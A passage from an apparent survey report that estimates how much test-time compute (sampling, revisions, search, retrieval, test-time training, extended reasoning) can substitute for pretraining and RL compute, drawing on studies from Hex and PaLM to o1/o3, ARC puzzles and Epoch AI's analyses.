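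For techniques that do use more test-time compute, the exchange rate has to account for compute per token as well as answer length. On two sets of maths problems, chain of thought helped the 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM more than scaling it up to 540 billion did. Google trained both versions on the same amount of data, so the gain is equivalent to about nine times the training compute. The written reasoning made answers up to ten times longer, but the larger model uses nine times as much compute for every token. The small model with a long answer therefore uses nearly the same test-time compute as the large model with a short one, and the rate for this pair is close to zero. Comparing answer lengths alone would give a rate of about 1 (log 10 divided by log 9).

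The same correction applies to verification, in which a model writes 100 solutions and a trained verifier picks one. Davidson and colleagues estimate that this uses 200 times the test-time compute of a single answer and gives a gain of more than 26-fold. That is only about eight times the test-time compute of a model 26 times larger, so the rate is at most 0.6. These favourable rates come from early models that had been answering hard problems with almost no working. Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains from chain of thought in more recent models.

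Retrieval looks up relevant documents and adds them to the question. In *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time Is a Compute Multiplier*, Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025) trained five models with between 5.6 × 10²¹ and 7.3 × 10²³ FLOP, then let each search the datasets that had supplied its training data. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, retrieval improved scores by as much as training with 4.9 times the compute would have, on average. This multiplier peaked at 7.2 for the second-smallest model and fell to 2.9 for the largest. Removing documents that overlapped with the test questions made little difference to the scores.

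Since the models had already trained on this material, the gain suggests that training extracts only part of what the data contain. The gain was also larger in science and engineering (6.2) than in the humanities (2.5), so retrieval probably does more than supply forgotten facts. However, the multiplier covers only training compute, and an exchange rate would also have to include the compute for searching the documents and reading the longer prompt.

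Retrieval also combines well with majority voting. Fang and colleagues estimate that for Llama 3.1 8B, voting alone was equivalent to multiplying training compute by 2.1, retrieval alone by 3.6, and both together by 8.1, slightly more than the product of the two. These figures rely on a curve fitted to other models, but they are consistent with the survey's view that techniques combine best when they work in different ways. Retrieval gives the model better material, and voting reduces random errors in how it uses that material.

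## How much test-time compute replaces pretraining in controlled experiments?

The language-model rates in the previous section are reconstructions from experiments that had other aims. A better estimate requires related models that differ mainly in pretraining (the long first phase of training, before any fine-tuning), with each model tested at several amounts of test-time compute. Jones could do this for Hex with little compute. Three later studies come close for other tasks. One varied pretraining through model size, another through the amount of text a single model had trained on, and the third through the number of puzzle examples. None of them reports an exchange rate, but the oldest puts limits on one, and the most recent has enough numbers for a rough estimate.

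### Revisions and search on competition problems

In 2024, shortly before the first reasoning models appeared, Snell and colleagues tested PaLM 2-S*, a Google language model, on MATH, a collection of high-school competition problems. They used 12,000 problems for training and 500 for testing. They chose mathematics because they expected extra test-time compute to help most when a model already has the knowledge it needs and the hard part is drawing inferences from it. A test of obscure facts would probably have favoured pretraining more.

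The model could use extra compute to revise its answers. The base model was bad at this, so Snell and colleagues fine-tuned it on sequences of up to four wrong answers followed by a correct one. They favored wrong answers whose text resembled the correct one. The fine-tuned model kept improving beyond four revisions, but it turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones at the next step, so a verifier or a majority vote had to pick an answer from the whole chain.

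The other way was to search with a verifier that scores each step of a solution. To train the verifier, they had the model finish a solution 16 times from each step and recorded how often it reached the right answer. Beam search guided by the verifier's scores helped on problems of medium difficulty. On easy problems, larger searches lowered accuracy, apparently because they found steps that the verifier overrated. Some of the resulting solutions were repetitive, and others were only one or two steps long.

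Snell and colleagues chose a test-time method for each problem based on its difficulty. They sampled 2,048 answers to each problem, ranked the problems by the share of correct answers, and divided them into five groups of about 100. Within each group, they used half the problems to choose the best method and the other half to measure it, then swapped the halves. Easy problems did best with a single long chain of revisions, and harder ones with a mixture of chains and fresh attempts. Choosing the method this way matched best-of-N sampling, in which a verifier picks one of N independent answers, with as little as a quarter of the compute.

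### Matching the two budgets

They then compared this system with a model that had about 14 times as many parameters and answered each problem once. They gave both the same total compute over their lifetimes.

Suppose the small model has N parameters, trains on D tokens, and would generate RD tokens over its lifetime if it answered every problem once. Its training takes 6ND FLOP and its inference takes 2NRD. A model with M times the parameters and the same data takes M times as much for both. If the small model may multiply its inference by k, the totals are equal when

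6ND + k × 2NRD = M(6ND + 2NRD).

Dividing by 2NRD and rearranging gives the matching factor introduced earlier,

k = M + 3(M − 1)/R.

The M term accounts for the extra compute the larger model uses on its answers, which the small model is also allowed to use. The second term is the compute saved on training, divided among all the answers. When R is small, there are few answers, so each gets a large compute budget. At R = 0.16, the small model generates about 41 times as many tokens as it trained on, and inference takes 93% of its total compute.

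Each win or loss puts a limit on the exchange rate. At R = 0.16, the small model's budget of 258 answers takes as much compute as about 18 answers from the larger model, which had 14 times as much training compute. If the two models perform equally well, the exchange rate is log 18 / log 14, or 1.10. The rate is lower than this if the small model wins and higher if it loses.

| R | Small model's budget, in its own single answers | The same budget, in the larger model's answers | Break-even exchange rate |
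|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 | 18 | 1.10 |
| 0.79 | 63 | 4.5 | 0.57 |
| 22 | 16 | 1.1 | 0.05 |

The 2024 calculation ignored the compute for the verifier. The published version, *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Parameters* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2025), counts it as equal to the compute for writing the answer. The factor becomes M + 1.5(M − 1)/R, and the same three budgets correspond to R values of 0.08, 0.40 and 11. This formula also includes verifier compute for the larger model, although that model gives only one answer, so a verifier has nothing to choose between. Counting verifier compute only for the small model raises the break-even rates to about 1.4, 0.8 and 0.3.

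### Where the small model won

When R was low, the small model was generally more accurate on the three easier groups of problems, and sometimes on the fourth. The larger model was usually more accurate on the two hardest groups or when R was high. In relative terms, the small model's accuracy ranged from 28% above the larger model's to 37% below it with revisions, and from 19% above to 53% below with search.

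On the easiest problems, revisions stayed ahead even at the smallest budget, so the rate there is below 0.3, and perhaps close to zero. On the hardest fifth, no method made much progress at any budget, so no amount of test-time compute in the experiment would have replaced the missing pretraining. A single benchmark thus contains almost the whole range of possible rates. Snell and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of compute are not "1-to-1 'exchangeable'", and an average over all 500 problems would mostly reflect the mixture of easy and hard ones. (A later section discusses why difficulty matters so much.)

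This is still a break-even test at a single size ratio, so the data don't show whether the rate would be the same for a model three times or a hundred times larger. The larger model always answered once, so there is no curve for it, and it might also have gained from a few extra samples.

The comparison probably also favours the small model because the larger one had more parameters but no more training data. A developer with 14 times the training compute would normally increase both. If each grew by the square root of 14, or about 3.7, the larger model would use only 3.7 times as much compute per token. At R = 22, the small model's budget would then fall from 16 answers to about 5.5, and the larger model would probably be stronger than the one tested. At R = 0.16, the budget would hardly change. Snell and colleagues left this case to later work. Roberts and colleagues have since varied parameters,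 data and repeated samples together in 106 small checkpoints, mainly to find the best way to divide a compute budget.

The totals also leave out the compute used to judge difficulty. Judging it took 2,048 samples per problem, about eight times the largest budget in the comparison, and the difficulty groups in the final test relied on knowing the correct answers. Groups based on the verifier's scores gave similar trends but needed just as many samples. A practical system would need a way to tell easy problems from hard ones with less compute.

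The small model did not always need an accurate verifier to win. When Snell and colleagues reversed the verifier's score 20% of the time, the small model could still win on easy and medium problems at low R. The version fine-tuned to revise could also win on easy and medium problems without a verifier, by taking a majority vote among independently sampled answers. Majority voting among the base model's answers generally lost to the larger model. Some of the small model's success therefore comes from the fine-tuning, which is a small amount of extra training rather than test-time compute.

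Other researchers have since obtained the main result with open models. Liu (2025), in *Can 1b LLM Surpass 405b LLM?*, reports that a model with 1 billion parameters can beat one with 405 billion on the same 500 problems if it gets enough well-chosen test-time compute. The size ratio is far larger than 14, but the models also differ in their training data and methods, so the result is weak evidence about the exchange rate.

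### Checkpoints from one training run

Comparing checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training, avoids the problem of unequal sizes because every checkpoint from one run has the same number of parameters and uses the same compute per token. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (Shah, Rushton and colleagues, 2025), a study from the company Essential AI, compared checkpoints of OLMo-2-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. The study varied the amount of training data and kept the parameters fixed, whereas Snell and colleagues varied the parameters and kept the data fixed.

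The test measures whether a model can recover from an error in a solution it didn't write. For each problem in GSM8K-Platinum, a cleaned-up version of GSM8K, another language model rewrote a correct solution with one error in it, such as a changed number, a missing step or an unnecessary calculation at the end. The OLMo checkpoint received the problem, the faulty solution and the word "Wait,", and had to continue to the right answer. There were 8,223 such cases.

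To trace a trade-off, Shah, Rushton and colleagues set several targets for the number of cases solved and plotted the compute each checkpoint needed to reach them. Training compute is estimated as 6ND, where D is the number of tokens the checkpoint has trained on, and test-time compute as 2N FLOP per word the model writes. Counting words instead of tokens makes every test-time value somewhat too low, but doesn't change the slope if the number of tokens per word is constant. Adding a second "Wait," gave weaker checkpoints another chance to reach the target.

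For each target, checkpoints with more training needed fewer words to solve the same number of cases, so the iso-performance curves slope downwards. The study does not report how steep they are. The checkpoints run from 546 billion to 6.06 trillion tokens, or from about 1.0 × 10²³ to 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so training compute varies by a factor of 11. At the Hex rate, the earliest checkpoint would have to write 17 times as much as the last one. Prompting the model twice to keep going is unlikely to lengthen an answer that much, so the rate is probably lower than in Hex, unless each curve covers only part of the checkpoint range.

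The estimate has two limitations. First, the study left one of this model's 11 checkpoints out of the chart as an outlier. That checkpoint, at 1.19 trillion tokens, was the only one between 604 billion and 1.75 trillion, so the chart has no data across 44% of its width on a logarithmic scale. Second, checkpoints from the middle of a run are usually weaker than models whose training was planned to end at that point, because developers lower the learning rate towards the end. Weak early checkpoints need more test-time compute to catch up, which would make the rate look higher than it is.

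"Wait," gives the model more time to reason, but part of its benefit comes from hinting that something is wrong, a hint the model doesn't get when working on an ordinary problem. In a separate test, Shah, Rushton and colleagues replaced it with "Wait, I made a mistake", and accuracy rose greatly although the prompt was only a few words longer. When plain "Wait," led the model to openly question the earlier reasoning, accuracy was about the same as with the longer prompt. Otherwise, it was about the same as with no prompt.

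### A grid of budgets for visual puzzles

The most complete set of measurements comes from much smaller models. *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck, 2026) tested every combination of five pretraining budgets and four test-time budgets on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids in which the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right in one of two guesses.

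Here the test-time compute is test-time training. Before answering a puzzle, the model trains on that puzzle's example pairs. After it makes its predictions, its weights return to their original values for the next puzzle. This training changes the weights, as pretraining does, but it counts as test-time compute because it is repeated for every puzzle.

One of the two models, VARC, has 18 million parameters and treats the grids as images. The other, TRM, has 7 million and passes its working repeatedly through the same small network. The budget in each phase is the total number of example pairs the model trains on:

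B = D × V × P,

where D is the number of original pairs, V is the number of variants of each puzzle (made by rotating, reflecting or recolouring it), and P is the number of times each variant appears. A typical puzzle has three pairs. With 51 variants shown 100 times each, B is 15,300, and with 1,001 variants it is 300,300. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck also tried each budget with the other number of variants, adjusting P to keep B the same. Pretraining used the 1,302 pairs from ARC's 400 training puzzles, with a budget of zero, 40 million or 130 million.

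The table gives the share of the 400 test puzzles solved, using whichever numbers of variants worked best for each pair of budgets.

| Pretraining budget | VARC, 15,300 at test time | VARC, 300,300 at test time | TRM, 15,300 at test time | TRM, 300,300 at test time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.1% | 35.5% | 2.4% | 19.6% |
| 40 million | 34.9% | 39.4% | 29.6% | 34.6% |
| 130 million | 34.3% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 37.5% |

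More test-time training improved results in every comparison. For TRM, it also made up for less pretraining, as long as the model had some. TRM with 40 million pretraining examples and the high test-time budget beat TRM with 130 million examples and the low budget in all four matched comparisons, by 1.9 to 4.0 points. A 20-fold increase in test-time compute therefore more than made up for a 3.25-fold cut in pretraining, so the exchange rate is below 2.5.

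Averaging over matched pairs of pretrained TRM runs in the grid gives a closer estimate. Raising the pretraining budget from 40 million to 130 million adds 2.1 points, or 4.2 per order of magnitude. Raising the test-time budget adds 4.7 points, or 3.6 per order of magnitude. The ratio of these two rates gives an exchange rate of about 1.15, close to the 1.18 in Hex.

The agreement may well be a coincidence. The individual gains from pretraining range from 0.4 to 4.1 points, each result comes from a single run, and the estimate depends on only four pretrained checkpoints. The two with 51 variants give a rate of 0.95, and the two with 1,001 give 1.36. The calculation also assumes that performance rises linearly with the logarithm of each budget, and two points per budget are too few to test this.

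Without pretraining, TRM's best result was 19.6%, well below its worst result with pretraining, 28.0%. Presenting a single puzzle 300,300 times did not teach TRM what it learns from other puzzles.

VARC, by contrast, solved 35.5% of puzzles with no pretraining and the high test-time budget, slightly more than the 34.9% it solved with 40 million pretraining examples and the low budget. The extra test-time compute thus replaced all of the pretraining. No exchange rate can describe this, because going from 40 million to zero is an infinite number of orders of magnitude. It is also the opposite of an L-shaped curve, which has a minimum level of training. This is probably because VARC trains at test time, so it can learn from scratch the skills that pretraining would have provided. A language model that samples or reasons for longer can't do that, since its weights stay the same.

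At the other end of the range, more pretraining did not reliably improve VARC. Going from 40 million to 130 million examples improved four of eight results and worsened the other four, with an average loss of half a point. Cutting pretraining from 130 million to 40 million examples therefore required no extra test-time compute to compensate.

Extra test-time compute could replace VARC's pretraining, but it took more time over the full test. Pretraining on 40 million examples took 86.5 hours on an A100 GPU. Without it, each puzzle took about 1,785 seconds instead of 112. The extra time equals the time saved by skipping pretraining after about 186 of the test's 400 puzzles.

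VARC's score depended about as much on how it used its pretraining budget as on the amount of test-time compute. With the same number of examples, pretraining on 1,001 variants of each puzzle instead of 51 lowered the score by 3.0 to 7.6 points in every comparison. Using 20 times as much test-time training raised the score by a median of 6.1 points.

The choice of data mattered even more. In its original release, VARC scored 54.5% after pretraining on about 400,000 example pairs, most of them generated by a program. That run also used 40 million presentations and the low test-time budget. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck left out the generated puzzles to keep the two models comparable, and VARC reached only 34.9% with the same two budgets. With only 1,302 pairs, 40 million presentations show each pair about 30,000 times in some form. It is not surprising that more pretraining stopped helping,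 and the low value of pretraining for VARC in this grid is partly a result of the small training set.

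## What is the rate for reasoning models?

The experiments on revisions, checkpoints and grid puzzles all varied pretraining. Developers of reasoning models also use training compute for reinforcement learning (RL), in which a pretrained model attempts problems and training reinforces whatever led to correct answers. A unit of RL compute may not replace the same amount of test-time compute as a unit of pretraining compute, so a reasoning model has two exchange rates.

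### Pretraining, RL and thinking

In the most common kind of RL for reasoning, the model writes a group of answers to one problem, and a checker gives each answer a reward R. Training then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

advantage = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Reinforcement learning raises the probability of tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of tokens in the other answers. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a technical report on a reasoning model, describes groups of 128 answers. The developers discarded problems that the model solved less than 10% or more than 80% of the time, because the model learns little from a group of nearly identical results.

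Suppose the log-linear equation from Hex also holds with two kinds of training compute:

score = p log P + q log C + b log I,

where P is pretraining compute, C is RL compute and I is test-time compute. The exchange rate between pretraining and thinking is then p/b, and the rate between RL and thinking is q/b.

The early reasoning models used little compute for RL. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) put the RL for DeepSeek-R1-Zero at 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. They also note that OpenAI used more than ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1.

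### Two charts from the launch of o1

OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024 with two charts of accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students. One chart plots accuracy against RL compute and the other against test-time compute, with compute on a logarithmic scale in both. *How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, October 2025) compares the slopes.

A hundredfold increase in test-time compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Ord concludes that RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude of compute for the same gain, so going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much RL compute. A chart from the o3 launch covers that whole range, though it uses a different version of AIME.

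| Chart | Increase in compute | Accuracy | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, thinking | 100 times | 20% to 80% | 30 points |
| o1, RL | 100 times | 33% to 66% | 16.5 points |
| o1 and o3, RL | 10,000 times | 26% to 88% | 15.5 points |

Dividing the RL gains by 30 gives exchange rates of 0.55 and 0.52, which Ord rounds to a half. At a rate of 0.5, ten times as much RL compute is worth about three times as much thinking. The rounding matters for large gains. At 16.5 points per tenfold increase, a 60-point rise takes about 4,300 times as much RL compute, less than half the 10,000 times implied by the rounded rate.

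The thinking slope is fairly typical. Ord finds the same climb from 20% to 80% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on another set of AIME-style problems, and for several OpenAI models on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. However, some combinations of model and test have a shallower slope or level off early.

OpenAI also published charts of accuracy against the number of tokens used. o3 had about ten times as much RL compute as o1 and needs about a third as many tokens to reach the same accuracy. Because this compares the two models at equal performance, it gives the exchange rate directly, at about 0.5. GPT-5 in turn needs about a third as many tokens as o3 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix software bugs. Ord says this would fit the same rate if GPT-5 had ten times as much RL compute as o3, but OpenAI has not published that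 figure, so the comparison can't test the rate.

Even the comparison of o1 with o3 probably overstates the benefit of RL. Ord had warned a few weeks earlier, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, that comparing public models from different generations inflates the apparent benefit of RL, because it includes every other improvement made in between. If o3 also had better data or a better base model, the rate for RL alone is below 0.5.

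### Answers that grow during training

The RL charts may also include some of the benefit of extra thinking, because models tend to write longer answers as RL proceeds. The same problem affected the training curve in Hex. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026), a study of competitive programming, found that accuracy at successive points in training rose linearly with the logarithm of the average number of reasoning tokens. Microsoft AI raised the limit on answer length during training in five stages, from 8,000 tokens to 128,000.

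The effect could be large. Suppose answers lengthen in proportion to the number of training steps. Total RL compute then grows as the square of the number of steps, because later steps take more compute than earlier ones. A hundredfold increase in RL compute therefore allows ten times as many steps and produces answers ten times as long. On the o1 thinking chart, making answers ten times as long adds 30 points. The RL chart rose by 33 points in total, which would leave only three points for better reasoning at a given length, and an exchange rate of 0.05.

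OpenAI has not said how much o1's answers grew during training, so 0.05 is an illustration, not an estimate. Unless the answers stayed the same length, the slopes of the two charts give only an upper limit on the rate for o1. The token comparison between o1 and o3 doesn't have this problem, so it is the better evidence for a rate near 0.5.

Answers getting longer during training might also help explain why RL has a shallow slope. Ord points to how little RL learns per FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth as much information as pretraining, which gets feedback on every token and not just on the final answer. But a constant disadvantage would only shift the RL curve sideways on a logarithmic axis. The curve becomes shallower only if the disadvantage grows during training, which happens if each reward requires an ever longer answer.

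### What a hundredfold increase in pretraining is worth

Ord then compares RL with pretraining, where each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 multiplied compute by about 100. Citing Jones's Hex study and Epoch AI, Ord estimates that a hundredfold increase in training compute is worth roughly a thousandfold increase in inference compute, an exchange rate of 1.5. If RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference, matching one of those GPT steps would take a millionfold increase in RL compute.

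Neither cited source gives exactly 1,000. Jones's factor of 15 per order of magnitude becomes 225 over two orders of magnitude. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the November 2025 version of the argument, Ord identifies the Epoch AI source as the survey by Villalobos and Atkinson. Their rate of 1.45 for repeated sampling with expensive checking gives about 800. These differences grow when RL doubles the exponent.

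| Pretraining rate | Thinking worth 100 times the pretraining | RL worth 100 times the pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (Ord's rounding) | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |
| 1.45 (Villalobos and Atkinson) | 800 times | 630,000 times |
| 1.18 (Jones) | 225 times | 50,000 times |

With Jones's rate and the unrounded RL rate of 0.55, the last figure falls to about 19,000. These increases are still very large, so the conclusion that RL is a slow substitute for pretraining still holds, but the factor of a million shouldn't be given much weight. The calculation also assumes that a unit of test-time compute is equally useful for searching Hex positions, sampling computer programs and writing a long chain of thought. It could easily be more useful for one of these than for another, and then the two rates can't be combined.

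Despite the poor rate, scaling RL added little to total training compute at first, because RL started so small. In Ord's example, o1's RL raised total training compute to 1.01 times the pretraining compute, and o3's raised it to 1.1 times. This tenfold increase in RL compute thus raised the total by only about 9%, for a gain equivalent to three times as much thinking. By July 2025, a chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4's RL compute had already caught up with its pretraining compute. At that point, another tenfold increase in RL compute multiplies the total by 5.5.

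The exchange rate therefore looks very different if the training side counts all training compute and not just RL:

| RL compute before a tenfold increase | Growth in total training compute | Exchange rate against the total, if the RL rate is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of pretraining | 1.09 times | 13 |
| 10% of pretraining | 1.8 times | 1.9 |
| Equal to pretraining | 5.5 times | 0.7 |
| Ten times pretraining | 9.2 times | 0.5 |

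Test-time compute goes from a very poor substitute for a little extra training at the top of the table to a good one at the bottom, even though the model responds to RL and thinking in the same way in every row.

### Epoch AI's reply

In a February 2026 reply, Epoch AI accepted much of this, including the point that extra test-time compute often seems more efficient than extra RL for tasks a model can already solve with enough thinking. Epoch was more skeptical of the factor of 10,000, because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of the o1 charts, the slopes come from only a few points, and scaling trends often depend on details that outsiders can't see.

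The missing numbers are the least serious of these objections. The November version of Ord's argument includes a later copy of the charts with relative compute marked on both axes, which confirms that each axis covers about two orders of magnitude. Relative compute is enough to calculate a slope on a logarithmic axis. The more serious objections are that the charts have few points and that both describe one family of models from one company on one kind of mathematics problem.

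Epoch AI also argues that the RL slope depends on the training method. It reads a chart by Khatri and colleagues as showing that their recipe, ScaleRL, has more than twice the slope of GRPO, the method DeepSeek used. If OpenAI's RL slope doubled while the thinking slope stayed the same, the exchange rate would rise from 0.5 to 1, and matching a hundredfold increase in thinking would take 100 times as much RL compute instead of 10,000. Epoch AI adds that OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient at the time of o1, since RL was such a small part of the total.

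Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how RL scales, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters. They describe the share of problems solved with the formula

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

Here R₀ is the pass rate at the start, A is the ceiling it approaches, C_mid is the compute at which half the gain has been achieved, and B controls how steep the curve is. The curve is S-shaped when compute is plotted on a logarithmic axis. A tenfold increase in compute adds about 0.58 × B × (A − R₀) to the pass rate at the midpoint and almost nothing near either end.

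A better recipe can therefore raise the exchange rate. Computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision lifted the ceiling A from 0.52 to 0.61, while other choices mostly changed B. Even a fixed recipe has no single rate, because the RL slope rises and then falls along the curve. A developer who measures the slope in the middle and extrapolates will overstate the value of later RL. Compute in these runs was also measured in GPU-hours, so some of the efficiency gain came from keeping chips busy rather than from learning more per FLOP.

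Extrapolating over a millionfold range looks especially risky given these curves. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) derives conditions under which straight lines and S-curves are both good local approximations to RL progress. When the paper used fitted curves to predict performance later in the same training runs, the predictions varied in reliability with the training data and the type of test.

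### Longer answers or better ones

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (Anson Ho and Arden Berg, August 2025) estimates how much of the improvement in the first reasoning models came from thinking longer. It measures this as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which pretraining compute would have to increase to produce the same improvement. Using an S-curve fitted to the benchmark scores and pretraining compute of OpenAI's GPT models, it estimates that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much pretraining compute to match o1 on GPQA Diamond. Across several models and three benchmarks, the central estimate is about ten times, with a range from 1 to 100, although the reasoning models had probably used less than 20% more training compute than their predecessors.

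To separate the effects of training and thinking, Ho and Berg used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can run with or without extended thinking. They assumed that it was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. Switching from the old model to the new one without extended thinking accounted for roughly half the gain on a logarithmic scale, and extended thinking accounted for the rest.

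That split yields a rough exchange rate between pretraining and thinking. If the total gain is tenfold, half of it on a log scale is a factor of about 3.2. Extended thinking multiplied the output by 10 to 20, so replacing half an order of magnitude of pretraining took 1 to 1.3 orders of magnitude more tokens, a rate of 2 to 2.6. Accounting for a larger model's greater compute per token would lower the rate to roughly 1.5 to 2.1. But if the total gain were 100, the token rate would be only 1 to 1.3, and if it were near 1, thinking would replace almost no pretraining. The estimate is so uncertain that it is compatible with almost every other rate for language models.

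Even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, and Ho and Berg counted the benefit of those tokens as a gain from training. Ord corrected for this with the same data by drawing a straight line through the reasoning model's scores at different answer lengths, extending it back to the length of the older model's answers, and measuring how far the older model falls below it. This gap is the benefit of RL at equal length, and the rest of the improvement comes from longer answers.

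| Test | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

We can use the slopes of the lines to express the gain at equal length as an amount of extra thinking. On MATH, making answers 30 times as long added 28 points, so a 6-point gain is equivalent to using about twice as many tokens. On the mock AIME problems, a hundredfold increase in tokens adds about 60 points, so a 4-point gain is equivalent to using about 1.4 times as many. The reasoning training was worth fairly little extra thinking on these two tests. This gain can't be turned into an exchange rate, as with VARC's missing pretraining, because the older model presumably had no comparable RL.

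The exact shares depend on fitting a straight line to accuracy, which must eventually flatten. Ord acknowledges that an S-curve would fit the mock AIME scores better, and reports that using one makes the gain at equal length larger but still clearly the smaller share.

More fundamentally, the effects of RL and longer answers are not separate. The older model would not have gained 28 points on MATH just by writing 30 times as much. RL taught the new model to use long chains of thought, so most of the improvement needed both. Attributing it all to longer answers makes sense for a company working out what each answer will cost, but not for someone asking whether an older model could catch up by thinking longer. Epoch AI makes the related point that RL enables models to do some tasks that they could not do before with any amount of test-time compute. For those tasks, RL extends the span, and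 we can't estimate RL's value from the exchange rate below the old limit.

The benefit also varied by benchmark, and about a tenth of those Ho and Berg examined showed essentially no improvement from reasoning. Scores barely changed on GeoBench, in which models guess where a photograph was taken. A model that doesn't recognise the landscape probably gains little from thinking for longer.

### An estimate from public scores

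By 2026 there were enough public results to look for the pretraining rate across many models at once. In August, Ruiloba Portilla combined scores and token counts from the testing company Artificial Analysis with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. The analysis groups models into bands of training compute, each half an order of magnitude wide, and their test runs into eight bands by the number of tokens used. It averages the ten best scores in each combination of bands, then joins the averages into a curve for each band of training compute.

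On GPQA Diamond, the curve for models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP reaches a score of 70% at 1.6 million tokens, and the curve for models with ten times as much training compute reaches it at 111,300 tokens. Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, in line with the survey by Villalobos and Atkinson. But the published token counts differ by a factor of only 14.4, which makes the rate 1.16 orders of magnitude of tokens per order of magnitude of training compute, almost the same as in Hex.

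The match is weaker evidence than it looks because the bands are wide. Two models from bands an order of magnitude apart may differ in training compute by 0.5 to 1.5 orders of magnitude, so a token gap of 1.16 orders of magnitude could mean a rate anywhere from 0.8 to 2.3. For closed models, the training compute is also an estimate, and Ruiloba Portilla warns that its error is large enough to affect the result.

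The two groups may also contain different kinds of model. The token counts are totals for a whole test run, and GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so if each model answered every question once, the groups used about 8,100 and 560 tokens per question. The first figure is typical of a reasoning model and the second of an ordinary chat model, so the comparison is probably between smaller models with reasoning training and larger ones without it. If so, some of the apparent benefit of thinking comes from RL, and a small model without that RL would need more tokens to catch up, if it could catch up at all.

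Averaging the ten best scores adds another distortion, because it selects only the top models in a band of dozens but includes every model in a band of ten. Newer models also get higher scores from the same number of tokens, so a band with more recent releases looks better for reasons unrelated to its training compute. Comparing two models from the same family and release date, such as gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, avoids most of this. On a test of reasoning over long documents, Ruiloba Portilla finds that making up for a tenfold cut in training compute takes about ten times as many tokens, a rate of 1, but the same objections apply to that result.

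### Experiments that hold more things fixed

Later experiments deliberately varied one or two of the three kinds of compute. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on human chess games, then used RL to teach them to solve chess puzzles. The models write out possible continuations, as chess moves rather than words, before choosing one. Across 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, the share of puzzles solved rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of RL compute. The slope was steeper for models pretrained on more games, and it grew about linearly with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens. A 1-billion-parameter language model showed the same pattern in mathematics.

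A single exchange rate between RL and thinking may therefore not hold across base models. If more pretraining makes RL more productive without changing the value of thinking, q/b goes up, and an estimate from o1 would be too low for a model with a better base. Shen and colleagues did not vary how long the models thought, so their results don't show whether more pretraining also changes the value of thinking.

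*Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Laber, Shafi and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The tasks were simple and could be made any size, such as adding a list of numbers. Larger models could handle longer lists, but their correct answers used about as many tokens as those of the smaller models. This may be because all five had learned from the same model's chains of thought.

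That result leaves out failed attempts. Without them, a larger model seems to save no thinking. In the fitted curves for addition, accuracy decays exponentially with list length, with a scale of about 26 numbers for the smallest model and 364 for the largest. If accuracy starts at 100% and decays to zero, the smallest model solves about 2% of lists of 100 numbers and the largest about 76%. With a perfect checker, the smallest model would need 34 times as many attempts as the largest, but each would take about one forty-seventh of the compute, so it would use slightly less compute overall. For lists of 200 numbers, it would need about 1,100 times as many attempts and 24 times as much compute. If training compute also differs by a factor of 47, the exchange rate is about −0.1 for the shorter lists and 0.8 for the longer ones.

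Repeated sampling also changes the value of RL. Cheng and colleagues trained two models of 12 and 14 billion parameters on mathematics problems and compared them with their starting points. RL usually raised the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, but often lowered the chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 attempts, especially in mathematics. RL had narrowed the range of approaches the models took to each question. The model with less RL is therefore sometimes better for someone who can check a thousand answers, and the exchange rate is then negative. But RL helped with both one attempt and 1,024 on BoxNet, a planning task where the 14-billion-parameter model had rarely succeeded before. Its success rate rose from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024.

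*Budget Internalization* (November 2026) comes closest to directly measuring RL against thinking. It studies RL with a fixed limit on answer length, and compares models before and after this training at a series of token budgets. In one comparison, the original model scored 0% at the smallest of six budgets and 78% at the largest. At those two budgets, a version trained with a limit of 4,000 tokens scored 17% and 48%, and one trained with a limit of 8,000 scored 1% and 54%.

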